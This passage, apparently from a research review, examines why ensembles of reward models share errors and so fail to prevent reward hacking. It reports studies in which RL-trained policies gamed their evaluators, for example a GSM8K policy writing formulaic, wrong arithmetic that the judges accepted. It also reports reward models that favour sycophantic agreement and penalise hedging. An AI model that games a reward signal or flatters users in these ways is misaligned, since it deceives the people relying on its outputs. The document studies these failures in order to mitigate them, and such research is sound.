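More comparisons of the same kind would make the lines more similar without bending them. The ensemble would need either training answers of 300 words or members that extrapolate differently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that comparisons also record only which answer is better, not by how much. A reward model can therefore fit them perfectly and still have errors of any size in its scores.

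Eisenstein and colleagues did not test their explanation, which fits the long summaries better than the lists. Summaries twice the usual length are unlike most of the training data, but one answer in twelve already contained a list. The new lists may have been unusual in other ways, for instance by appearing where a plain sentence would do, but the measurements don't cover this.

They also expect the problem to affect other uncertainty estimates that don't account for distance from the training data, including dropout and Osband and colleagues' epistemic networks. They recommend methods that represent this distance explicitly.

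### Four evaluators from different families

Rentschler and Roberts used evaluators that had much less in common than the T5 reward models. They trained a Qwen3 policy to solve problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The evaluators were the current version of the policy and fixed copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. Each was given the problem, the solution and the final answer and asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the average log-probability of "Yes".

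With this average, a very low probability from one evaluator takes away much of a solution's reward. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%, whereas a plain average of the probabilities would be about 75%. Even so, using four evaluators instead of one only made the reward smoother, and accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

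When the policy was its only evaluator, its solutions became formulaic late in training. They repeated the final answer or called it the only logical conclusion. In one example, a customer has chosen $15 of food and must reach an $18 minimum, so the answer is $3. The policy gave 12 as the answer before doing any arithmetic, incorrectly added the items up to $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluators' weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to say yes. With four evaluators, the policy again found templates that most of them endorsed.

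At least two of the four were also vulnerable on their own. Accuracy peaked and then fell when SmolLM3 was the only evaluator, and it collapsed in longer training when Qwen3 judged its own outputs.

This evidence is stronger than the T5 results because GSM8K has exact answers, so the fall in accuracy cannot be an artefact of the reference evaluator. It is harder to interpret in other respects. All four evaluators received the same prompt, so their shared weakness may come partly from the prompt. The training objective also had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved. Rentschler and Roberts do not report each evaluator's reward separately, and "most" is consistent with one evaluator not being fooled.

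### Biases in five strong reward models

These evaluators were prompted language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about which errors are common among reward models trained on preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference-trained models. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which applies one training procedure to different bases: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two are a Llama 3.1 8B reward model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa.

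Most of the tests changed one feature of an answer without changing whether it was correct. In the length test, the reward model chose between a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem and a correct one, which was either of ordinary length (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. In the hedging test, the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In the sycophancy test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise answer correctly. The style test measured how strongly rewards rose with an answer's likelihood under one language model relative to its likelihood under several others.

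The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer was padded or hedged. The figure after each arrow is the change that remained after correction.

| Reward model | Padded | Hedged | Agreed with user's wrong answer | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | −27.1 → −0.8 | 31% | 0.25 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | −23.1 → −1.8 | 24% | 0.24 |
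| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | −30.6 → +1.5 | 43% | 0.37 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | −22.6 → −0.5 | 58% | 0.27 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | −9.4 → +3.6 | 63% | 0.18 |

All five reward models penalized hedging, often favored answers that agreed with a user's mistake, and gave higher scores to answers in the style of Qwen2.5-7B. The hedging result is the most worrying for ensembles. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, each of the five scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. The AllenAI model was an exception on another dataset, PlausibleQA, where it usually scored a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

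The style result is less certain, because an answer that is relatively likely under a good language model may simply be a better answer.

Length and answer order also affected every reward model, but not all in the same direction. DeBERTa scored padded solutions higher, while the four newer models scored them lower. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this curation overcorrected. When a question listed its options in a sentence, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct one came last, while the others generally did better if it came first. Averaging could cancel some of these opposing biases, but an ensemble of the four newer models would still penalise long answers.

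The five models are not independent evidence, because three had the same training procedure and two had the same Llama base. DeBERTa differs from the rest in both respects, so the biases it shares with them probably have a broader cause, perhaps annotators' preferences. Fein and colleagues did not report whether the models made mistakes on the same questions. But a policy trained against their average score can exploit a shared bias even if their mistakes fall on different questions. If every member tends to raise the score of an agreeable answer, the policy is rewarded for agreeing.

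### Removing a bias from the score

The correction works on the reward model's final hidden state h. Fein and colleagues average the hidden states of answers with a feature and of otherwise similar answers without it, then take the difference and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction p. They subtract the part of h that lies along p before the scoring layer reads it. With a linear scoring layer w, the score w·h becomes

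w·h − (p·h)(w·p),

so a feature that lies entirely along p no longer affects the score.

The intervention almost removed the penalty for hedging, considerably reduced most length biases, and significantly reduced the effect of answer order in some models. Removing the length, order and hedging biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

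The correction did not work for sycophancy. On one set of tasks, it cut the Skywork Qwen 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%, but it also cut agreement with helpful ones from 57% to 17%. On GSM8K questions, it made the AllenAI model agree with wrong suggestions more often. Agreement with correct users and agreement with mistaken ones seem to lie along much the same direction, so subtracting it also removes useful information. Fein and colleagues conclude that style, too, is too entangled with content for this kind of correction.

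### Biases that optimization did and did not exploit

A bias in a reward model becomes a reward hack only if optimization exploits it. Fein and colleagues did not train policies, but they tested the length correction in best-of-n selection with 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem. Correcting DeBERTa raised the accuracy of the selected solutions from 32.8% to 36.4%. For the four newer models, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, although padding had reduced their accuracy in the artificial test by 7.5 to 25 points. These models' scores hardly depended on length among ordinary solutions to the same problem, so there was little bias to exploit.

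Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained policies against the Skywork Llama model, one of the same five. They used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters as the policy and ran each condition with four random seeds. Although the reward model was strongly biased against hedging, training on the ordinary reward did not make the policy overconfident. Its expressed confidence and its accuracy on factual questions both stayed at their original levels.

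That changed when they subtracted a penalty for length. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly, even though the reward model tended to favor agreement with users.

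Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which blocking one way to a higher score shifts optimization pressure to another. They attribute the change to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which the reward model already scores poorly. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the change, but it did not include a reward model without the hedging bias, so shorter answers alone may explain part of the loss.

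The formula for the shift in average length suggests why a large bias can have little effect. The shift is proportional to the feature's variance among the starting policy's answers, so a bias against hedging can reduce it only slightly in a policy that seldom hedges. A reward model's bias on constructed test pairs is therefore a poor guide to what a particular policy will learn from it.

A policy trained against an ensemble could also substitute one reward hack for another. If the members' length biases cancel but they all penalize hedging, a confident tone becomes a relatively easier way to gain reward. No one has yet tested this by training a policy against an ensemble of these five models.

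## What reward models inherit from their pretrained base

Reward models fine-tuned from the same base make many of the same mistakes, even though underspecification predicts that separate training runs will produce different reward models that make mistakes on different answers. Where the training data do not determine how a model scores an answer, the starting point of training often does, and the members of a same-base ensemble start from almost the same point.

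### How the starting point settles an open choice

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an epidemic that has two unknowns, the rate at which an infected person infects others and the number of days an infection lasts. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one divided by the duration. Early case counts determine this difference but not the two unknowns separately. Growth of 0.3 per day fits a transmission rate of 0.5 with infections that last 5 days, but also a rate of 0.4 with infections that last 10 days. The epidemic peaks with 23% of the population infected at once in the first case and 40% in the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' example, two such solutions fit the early data identically but differ by orders of magnitude at the peak. The initial guess for the duration determined which solution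 gradient descent returned.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained base. D'Amour and colleagues took five versions of BERT that differed only in pretraining seed and fine-tuned each one 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The team then measured how much more similar each model rated a sentence about a nurse, for example, to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". Across professions, the correlation between this gap and the actual share of women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model.

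The pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed both contributed to these differences. The paper's F statistics compare the variation between pretrained versions with the variation within them. With 20 runs per version, they imply that the pretraining seed accounts for about (F − 1)/(F + 19) of the variance. That share is 30% for gender bias in the similarity task and 26% for gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. It ranges from 16% to 55% on twelve stress tests of judging whether one sentence follows from another. These figures are rough because there were only five pretraining runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a stronger effect in a similar pronoun test, where averages over five fine-tuning runs varied by ±0.11 between pretraining seeds but by only ±0.05 between random groups of five runs.

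The fine-tuning seed therefore gives a same-base ensemble some real diversity, but all members share the part that depends on pretraining.

### A reward model with two weights

A linear model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that a reward model sees only the length and the substance of an answer and computes

r = w₁·length + w₂·substance.

True quality is equal to substance. In every training answer, however, length and substance happen to be equal, so an answer with substance s also has length s. If training minimizes the squared error of the score, the loss for that answer is

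(w₁s + w₂s − s)² = s²(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights and is lowest when that sum is 1. Its derivative with respect to either weight is the same, 2s²(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and leaves w₁ − w₂ unchanged. If the weights start at (0.8, 0), their sum has to grow by 0.2, so each weight gains 0.1 and training ends at (0.9, 0.1). The order of the data affects only how fast the weights reach these values.

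| Starting weights | Final weights | Score of an ordinary answer (2, 2) | Score of a long, empty answer (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 2 | 2.7 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | 2 | 0.3 |
| True quality | | 2 | 0 |

All three models score answers like those in training perfectly, so validation data cannot be used to distinguish them. Five ensemble members that start at (0.8, 0) all give the empty answer 2.7 points. If a random scoring layer shifts each starting weight by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, the scores for the empty answer vary around 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.21. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean still leaves about 2.5 points for an answer worth nothing. But if one member starts at (0.8, 0) and another at (0, 0.8), they give the empty answer 2.7 and 0.3 points, a clear warning that at least one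 score is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to any number of features. Gradient descent on a linear model ends at

w = w* + Pw₀,

where w* is the shortest weight vector that fits the data and Pw₀ is the part of the starting weights w₀ that has no effect on any training example. In the table, w* is (0.5, 0.5), and for a start at (0.8, 0), Pw₀ is (0.4, −0.4). The training data determine w*, and the base determines Pw₀.

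More training data of the same kind would not change Pw₀. Adding a few long, empty answers with a correct score of 0 would remove the whole error, because they force w₁ to be 0 regardless of the initial weights. A small preference dataset that separates two features can therefore remove an inherited error that would survive a very large dataset that never separates them.

Real reward models learn from comparisons, but the result is much the same. If the two answers in each pair differ equally in length and substance, the Bradley-Terry loss also moves both weights by the same amount. When the labels contain no noise, though, the loss keeps falling as the sum of the weights grows. Weights that start at (0.8, 0) reach 5.4 and 4.6 when their sum is 10. The inherited difference of 0.8 is then small compared with the weights, so members with different bases largely agree. They still overrate the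 empty answer, because length and substance always differed by the same amount in the training pairs.

### Where deep networks depart from the linear picture

Fine-tuning usually changes a deep network's features as well as the weights on them. The gradient from one example then depends on what the network has learned from earlier ones, so the order of the data can affect the result. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, would also erase an inherited difference if training lasted long enough. A shared base therefore does not fully determine how a fine-tuned model behaves. D'Amour and colleagues analysed how similarity ratings differed among the twenty fine-tuned versions of one BERT model. The main pattern accounted for 22% of the variation, and at its extremes it matched gender stereotypes about professions.

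The same paper contains a theoretical result closer to what happens under optimization. It concerns networks with a random first layer that stays fixed while training adjusts the second. Two such networks with different first layers have the same error on familiar data. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, tripled that network's error but hardly changed the other's. Two networks with the same first layer would learn identical second layers in this setting, so the shift would harm both equally. A frozen pretrained base resembles the fixed first layer, although its features are far from random.

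The linear model that started from zero gave length and substance equal weight, but deep networks often rely on whichever feature is simpler, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. A straight boundary could separate the labels using the simplest feature, while the other features needed boundaries made of several pieces. The trained networks used only the simplest feature. Shuffling its values among the examples reduced accuracy to chance, whereas shuffling all the other features made no difference. Networks trained on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

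In some of the artificial datasets, networks relied on the simplest feature even though it was less accurate than the others. Ensembles of independently trained networks did not help, because every member relied on the same feature. Simplicity bias can therefore produce shared errors even when members start from different initial weights. It may be one reason that T5 reward models with separate bases still led policies to the same reward hacks.

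However, what counts as simple depends on the number of examples and the optimizer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the rule and its mistakes. Suppose a simple rule is right 95% of the time. Correcting its mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per label. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the simple rule gives the shorter description until there are about 3,500 examples, after which the perfect rule does. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports on networks trained on images of digits with a misleading pixel. Ordinary gradient descent followed the more dominant feature, while a newer optimizer called Muon learned both features together. Muon did better than gradient descent when the pixel was bright and worse when it was faint.

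How simple a feature is for a reward model probably also depends on the base. If pretraining has already given the feature its own direction in the hidden state, the scoring layer can use it directly. Length and hedging seem to have such directions, since Fein and colleagues removed most of the bias each one causes by subtracting a single direction. This is an inference from the correction, and no experiment has yet measured which features a base makes easy to use and then checked whether its reward models rely on them.

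### "Love" and "freedom"

The most direct evidence of inheritance in reward models comes from two studies of one-word answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. It scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data. The Gemma model's highest-scoring tokens were variants of "love", and the Llama model's were variants of "freedom".

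The base model explained 27% of the variance in how similarly pairs of reward models ranked the tokens. This is weaker evidence of the base's influence than it looks, because base, size and quality varied together. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and ranked highest of the ten models on RewardBench, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion. When the regression also included size, developer and RewardBench rank, rank explained most of the similarity, and the effect of the base was no longer significant at the 5% level. A stepwise analysis kept the base as a predictor, but its coefficient was 0.05, compared with 0.69 for rank.

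In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues used the same ten models to score 263 words instead of the full vocabulary. The words came from a psychological word list that separates agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") from communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). Half of the 54 prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. On prompts asking for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on prompts asking for the worst thing.

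The difference had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. If two normal distributions differ by this much, a random value from the higher one exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap considerably. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the families' shared vocabulary, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also gave love and friendship high scores.

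The reversal under negative prompts matters because without it, a model might just be giving some words high scores regardless of the question. That tendency may explain part of the results from a second word list, which covers moral concepts. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst. The 54 prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because they combine three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time" and three ways of asking for a single word.

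### The same difference before any preference training

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in the language models. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models assigned to 82 nouns from the agency and communion list. The instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for the worst thing. The pretrained-only versions did too, so instruction tuning cannot be the only source.

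They also turned the comparison between two language models into a reward. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + C(x),

so any pair of language models implies a reward that would turn one into the other. Tokens that both models consider almost impossible can still have extreme ratios, so Christian and colleagues multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. To check the measure, they trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered them.

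The reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model scored "Freedom" highest of the more than 85,000 tokens the models share, and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so using larger base models may not reduce the differences that reward models inherit.

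These results show that the difference arises before preference training. They don't show how it affects the reward, since a standard reward model lacks the layer that produces token probabilities. Christian and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues fine-tuned their own reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), with identical data and settings, to track the gap between the two families during training. The gap was widest at the start. When the models were trained on 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant.

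Training continued to change the token rankings during the plateau, while the gap between agency and communion words remained. The rank correlations with the final token order imply that, about 40% of the way through training, 12% of token pairs in the Llama model and 7% in the Gemma model were still in the opposite order from the one they ended in. The linear example predicts this pattern if the preference data contained little evidence about these words.

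Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset. The quantity of data mattered much more than its source. Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma seemed to require about 100,000 comparisons or more, roughly twice as many as Coste and colleagues used for their ensembles. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 favoured communion words even more than the Gemma model did, and it still differed from both other families at the largest quantity of data tested.

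A large gap also remained between public Llama-based and Gemma-based models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, these models keep the base's token-prediction layer, and their training includes a term that preserves the base's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. The result shows that a large dataset doesn't guarantee the removal of an inherited difference, but it doesn't show that ordinary training on 630,000 comparisons would leave one.

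### From a difference in values to an error

There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is, so a higher score for "freedom" is not in itself a mistake. But the controlled experiment used the same preference labels, from one group of annotators, for both families. If two models rank the words differently, at least one is wrong about that group's preferences, although the experiment can't show which one or by how much.

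Other studies link the base to mistakes that are easier to identify. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that performance varied considerably when only the base model changed, with the same preference data. Fein and colleagues cite an analysis in which reward models ranked answers from their own base's lineage slightly higher than other answers. This bias would be serious in a same-base ensemble, especially if the policy comes from the same lineage, because every member would overrate the policy's natural style.

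Testing one-word answers is another limitation, because reward models normally score whole paragraphs and a single word is unlike most of their training data. By the linear account, inheritance should be strongest on such answers, so the effect on ordinary ones may be smaller. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers and found similar patterns, but the search covered only one small Gemma-based model, and many of the answers were ungrammatical. Behaviour on unusual answers is still relevant, because optimization moves a policy towards them.

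Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and could exaggerate how much survives from the base. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides some evidence that the effect is not limited to LoRA, though in language models rather than reward models. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two bases, OLMo and T5, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models from different bases were on average 12% further apart in their biases than models from the same base. The difference was only 4% when the models were grouped by instruction data. These runs also used LoRA, but fully fine-tuned models based on Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same grouping by base.

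The most important limitation of the Christian studies for ensembles is that Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, tokenizer, training text and instruction tuning as well as seed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models built on several instruction-tuned versions of one Llama model performed differently from one another, and better than a reward model built on the original pretrained version, so skills from post-training seem to carry over. The Christian studies show that a base can have a lasting effect on reward models, but they do not measure how strongly errors correlate within a same-base ensemble. The BERT and T5 experiments remain the better evidence for the effect of the pretraining seed alone.

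### Errors from the base and errors from the labels

Researchers can tell the two sources apart by training several bases on several preference datasets, as Itzhak and colleagues did with instruction data. An error probably comes from the base if it persists when the dataset changes, and from the labels or the choice of answers if it persists when the base changes. By this test, the difference between agency and communion words probably comes from the base, since it appeared with two unrelated preference datasets.

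Other errors seem to come from the data. According to research reviewed by Lamparth and colleagues, longer answers are over-represented among those annotators chose, and annotators tend to reward answers that match the user's beliefs. A reward model can learn these tendencies whatever its base. The penalty for hedging probably also comes from the data, because all three Skywork models have it despite their different bases. The penalty for padded answers depends on both the base and the data. It differed among the Skywork models, which share a training procedure, but it differed more between two reward models that have the same Llama base and different developers.

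Errors that reward models learn from their training data need not reflect what people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features such as length, structure and jargon had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained models but −0.12 with human preferences. The paper traces this partly to differences between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data. A feature can be more common in chosen answers without being the reason people chose them, just as length was correlated with substance in the linear example.

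In that example, the long, empty answer received 2.7 points, of which 1.5 came from data that never separated length from substance and 1.2 from the starting weights. Averaging over many different bases would remove the 1.2 if their starting weights varied evenly around zero, but it would leave the 1.5. Data that separated length from substance would remove both. But if the annotators had actually preferred long answers, the data would have determined the wrong weights, and neither a new base nor more labels from the same annotators would help.

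Some errors are harder to attribute to either the base or the dataset because they appear with all of them. In the 2025 study, all ten reward models gave higher scores to more common English words as answers for the best thing ever. After adjusting for how positive the words are, the effect remained significant in only two models for the best thing ever, but in eight for the worst. Christian and colleagues suspect that the influence of word frequency comes from pretraining. Since all large language models learn from text with similar word frequencies, changing the base would not remove such an error.

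The cause of the low scores for references to some minority groups is similarly unclear. Users of a ranking website placed "Black people" around 200th among more than 7,000 people, things and concepts, while the ten reward models ranked the term 6,591st on average. The website's users are not a representative sample, but the gap is very large. Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is preference data in which these groups appear mostly in unsafe, rejected answers. The models' pretraining text could also have contributed, but the training data for these public reward models is too poorly documented to test this cleanly.

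## How far models trained from one checkpoint come to differ

Ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint can differ only through what happens after that checkpoint. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of how much such models differ. Its figures are for next-token language models, so they do not carry over directly to reward models. But the researchers trained many small models from scratch and let copies separate at chosen points, which nobody has done with reward models.

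### Disagreement as the gain from averaging

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure disagreement by how much combining the members improves their predictions. A member's loss is the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability it gave to the token y that actually came next. The ensemble averages its members' log-probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The spread is then

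spread = average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble.

For two members A and B, the spread at each position is

−log Σ √(q_A(y)·q_B(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It depends only on the predictions, not on which token follows. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and A gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while B gives them 20% and 80%. The sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the spread is 0.22 nats. If A and B agree, the spread is zero. With squared errors, the same subtraction gives the variance of the members' scores around their mean.

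Most of an ensemble's avoidable error remains after averaging and does not show up as disagreement, even when the members come from separate pretraining runs. Curves fitted to five families of models that differed only in seed imply that spread among members would make up 13 to 20% of the avoidable loss at a trillion parameters. These figures are extrapolations and depend on an estimate of the lowest possible loss. Spread falls by 17 to 37% when model size grows tenfold, but the remaining error falls faster, so disagreement should account for a larger share of the error in larger models.

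### Copies that separate partway through training

In the main experiment on shared training, the team trained models with 0.8 to 170 million parameters to predict text one byte at a time. At four points in training, they copied a model and its optimizer state, then trained the copy on the same remaining text in a different order. They compared the spread between the original and the copy with that between the original and an independent model, which had different starting weights and a different data order throughout.

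| Share of training in common | Spread, relative to independent models |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66–72% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |

Models that share a fraction f of their training lose approximately 0.857·f^0.445 of the spread seen among independently trained models. Separating halfway through training therefore loses about 63% of the spread. Early training has the largest effect for its length, since sharing only the first eighth loses about a third. Copies that separated almost immediately differed nearly as much as independent models, so the similarity comes mostly from shared training rather than shared starting weights.

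The experiment had only one original and one independent model at each size, and the formula cannot hold up to f = 1, where the spread must be zero. Fine-tuning a reward model is close to f = 1 because pretraining uses far more text than preference training. But fine-tuning also introduces a new objective and a random scoring layer, which this experiment did not include and which may add considerable diversity. By the earlier estimate from the T5 experiment, reward models with the same base had 27 to 59% of the seed-dependent variance of those with separate bases, while the formula would give only about 14%.

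LoRA reduced diversity further. Pairs of LoRA models that separated at the 62.5% point had only 9 to 18% of the spread between independent models, even though they trained on all the remaining text. Combining two of them gave a higher loss than continuing to train one full model. The LoRA models used different optimizer settings, which may account for part of the difference.

### Rewarding disagreement directly

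If shared training makes copies too similar, one could reward them for differing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this on copies that separated at the 62.5% point. The original trained as usual, while the copy minimized

its own loss − 2λ·(spread between copy and original).

At λ = 1, this means choosing the copy that gives the pair the best combined prediction. The next table shows the results, in bits per byte of text, for a model with 2.8 million parameters.

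| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Loss of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, no reward for disagreement | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Copy, λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Copy, λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent models | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The reward increased disagreement but brought hardly any improvement. Across four model sizes, the spread at λ = 1 was 2.30 to 2.72 times as large as without the reward, but the members' higher average loss offset 93 to 106% of the increase. Much of the copy's disagreement probably came from being wrong where the original was right. Independent models had four times the spread of the ordinary copy at the same average loss, so models can differ more without being less accurate.

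This result is discouraging for same-base ensembles, but it does not rule out diversity training for reward models. The experiment counted errors on ordinary text, whereas an ensemble can catch reward hacks only if its members score unusual answers differently. Gaining that disagreement could justify a small loss of accuracy on ordinary answers.

### Regions of low loss

The idea that fine-tuned copies stay close together comes from earlier work on image classifiers. Training moves a network's weights towards settings where the loss is low. Researchers check whether two trained networks have ended up in the same low-loss region by averaging their weights in various proportions and testing each mixture. If the mixtures all work about as well as the two networks, no barrier of higher loss separates them.

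Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, interpolated between the weights of pairs of trained networks. They found no barrier of poor performance between networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint. Networks trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights. The interpolated networks still worked when one fine-tuned network had learned from photographs and the other from clip art or quick drawings, and they sometimes performed better than either original network.

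*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint with ensembles of five fine-tuned from separate pretraining runs. On SUN-397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, the single-checkpoint ensemble reached 62.2% accuracy after ordinary supervised pretraining, and the separate-run ensemble reached 64.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, they reached 85.7% and 86.8%.

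Using higher learning rates and longer training to push the members further apart helped up to a point, but members that left the low-loss region lost the benefits of pretraining, which made the ensemble worse. The most successful method first fine-tuned one network and then trained the others from it. With the best settings, this closed 39 to 81% of the gap on these two datasets, so models trained from one checkpoint can be more diverse than ordinary fine-tuning makes them.

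However, the distance between two models' weights is only a rough guide to whether they make the same mistakes. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned networks make more similar mistakes than networks trained from scratch. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks made 3,165 mistakes in common and 1,203 that only one of them made. For two networks trained from scratch, the figures were 5,359 and 1,631. The fine-tuned pair had fewer unshared mistakes mainly because it made fewer mistakes altogether. The correlation between two networks' errors, calculated from these counts and the reported accuracies, is about 0.78 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.77 for the other. Networks in different regions of weight space can thus have strongly correlated errors, probably because some images are hard for any network with this architecture and training data.

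### One hundred fine-tuned versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give the best-known evidence that fine-tuning seeds matter. They fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on new examples like those in training ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

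In the training data, a sentence that uses the same words as another usually follows from it. A second test contained sentences for which this pattern fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, depending on the seed.

But the 100 models also had a lot in common. Two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the ordinary examples. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on at most 73%. All 100 models were wrong on the same 526 of 9,815 examples, about a third of the mistakes an average model made. On the second test, results were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories. In the sixth, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Disagreement there would be a useful warning, but a majority vote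 would not reliably find the right answer.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that fine-tuned networks stay in one region. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) offers an explanation, as its experiments on language tasks suggest that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint end up in a few regions rather than one. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), dividing the 100 BERT models by region gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by whether they relied on the word-overlap shortcut. An ensemble trained from one base may therefore contain many near-copies of a few ways of generalizing, so adding seeds helps little unless they reach a new region.

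### Separate halves of the preference data

Another way to make members differ is to train them on different data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the source of the HELPFULNESS data, trained two reward models on separate halves of its preference data to check for overoptimization.

If the first model's score rises and the second's does not, the policy is probably exploiting a mistake specific to the first model, such as one it learned from a few wrong labels. If both scores rise, the two models may still share an error, either from similar pretraining data, as Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out, or from annotators with the same habits. The check can reveal overoptimization but cannot rule it out. The networks trained on photographs and clip art suggest that using separate data may not make the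 models very different. Gleave and Irving's resampling of the preference data also had little effect.

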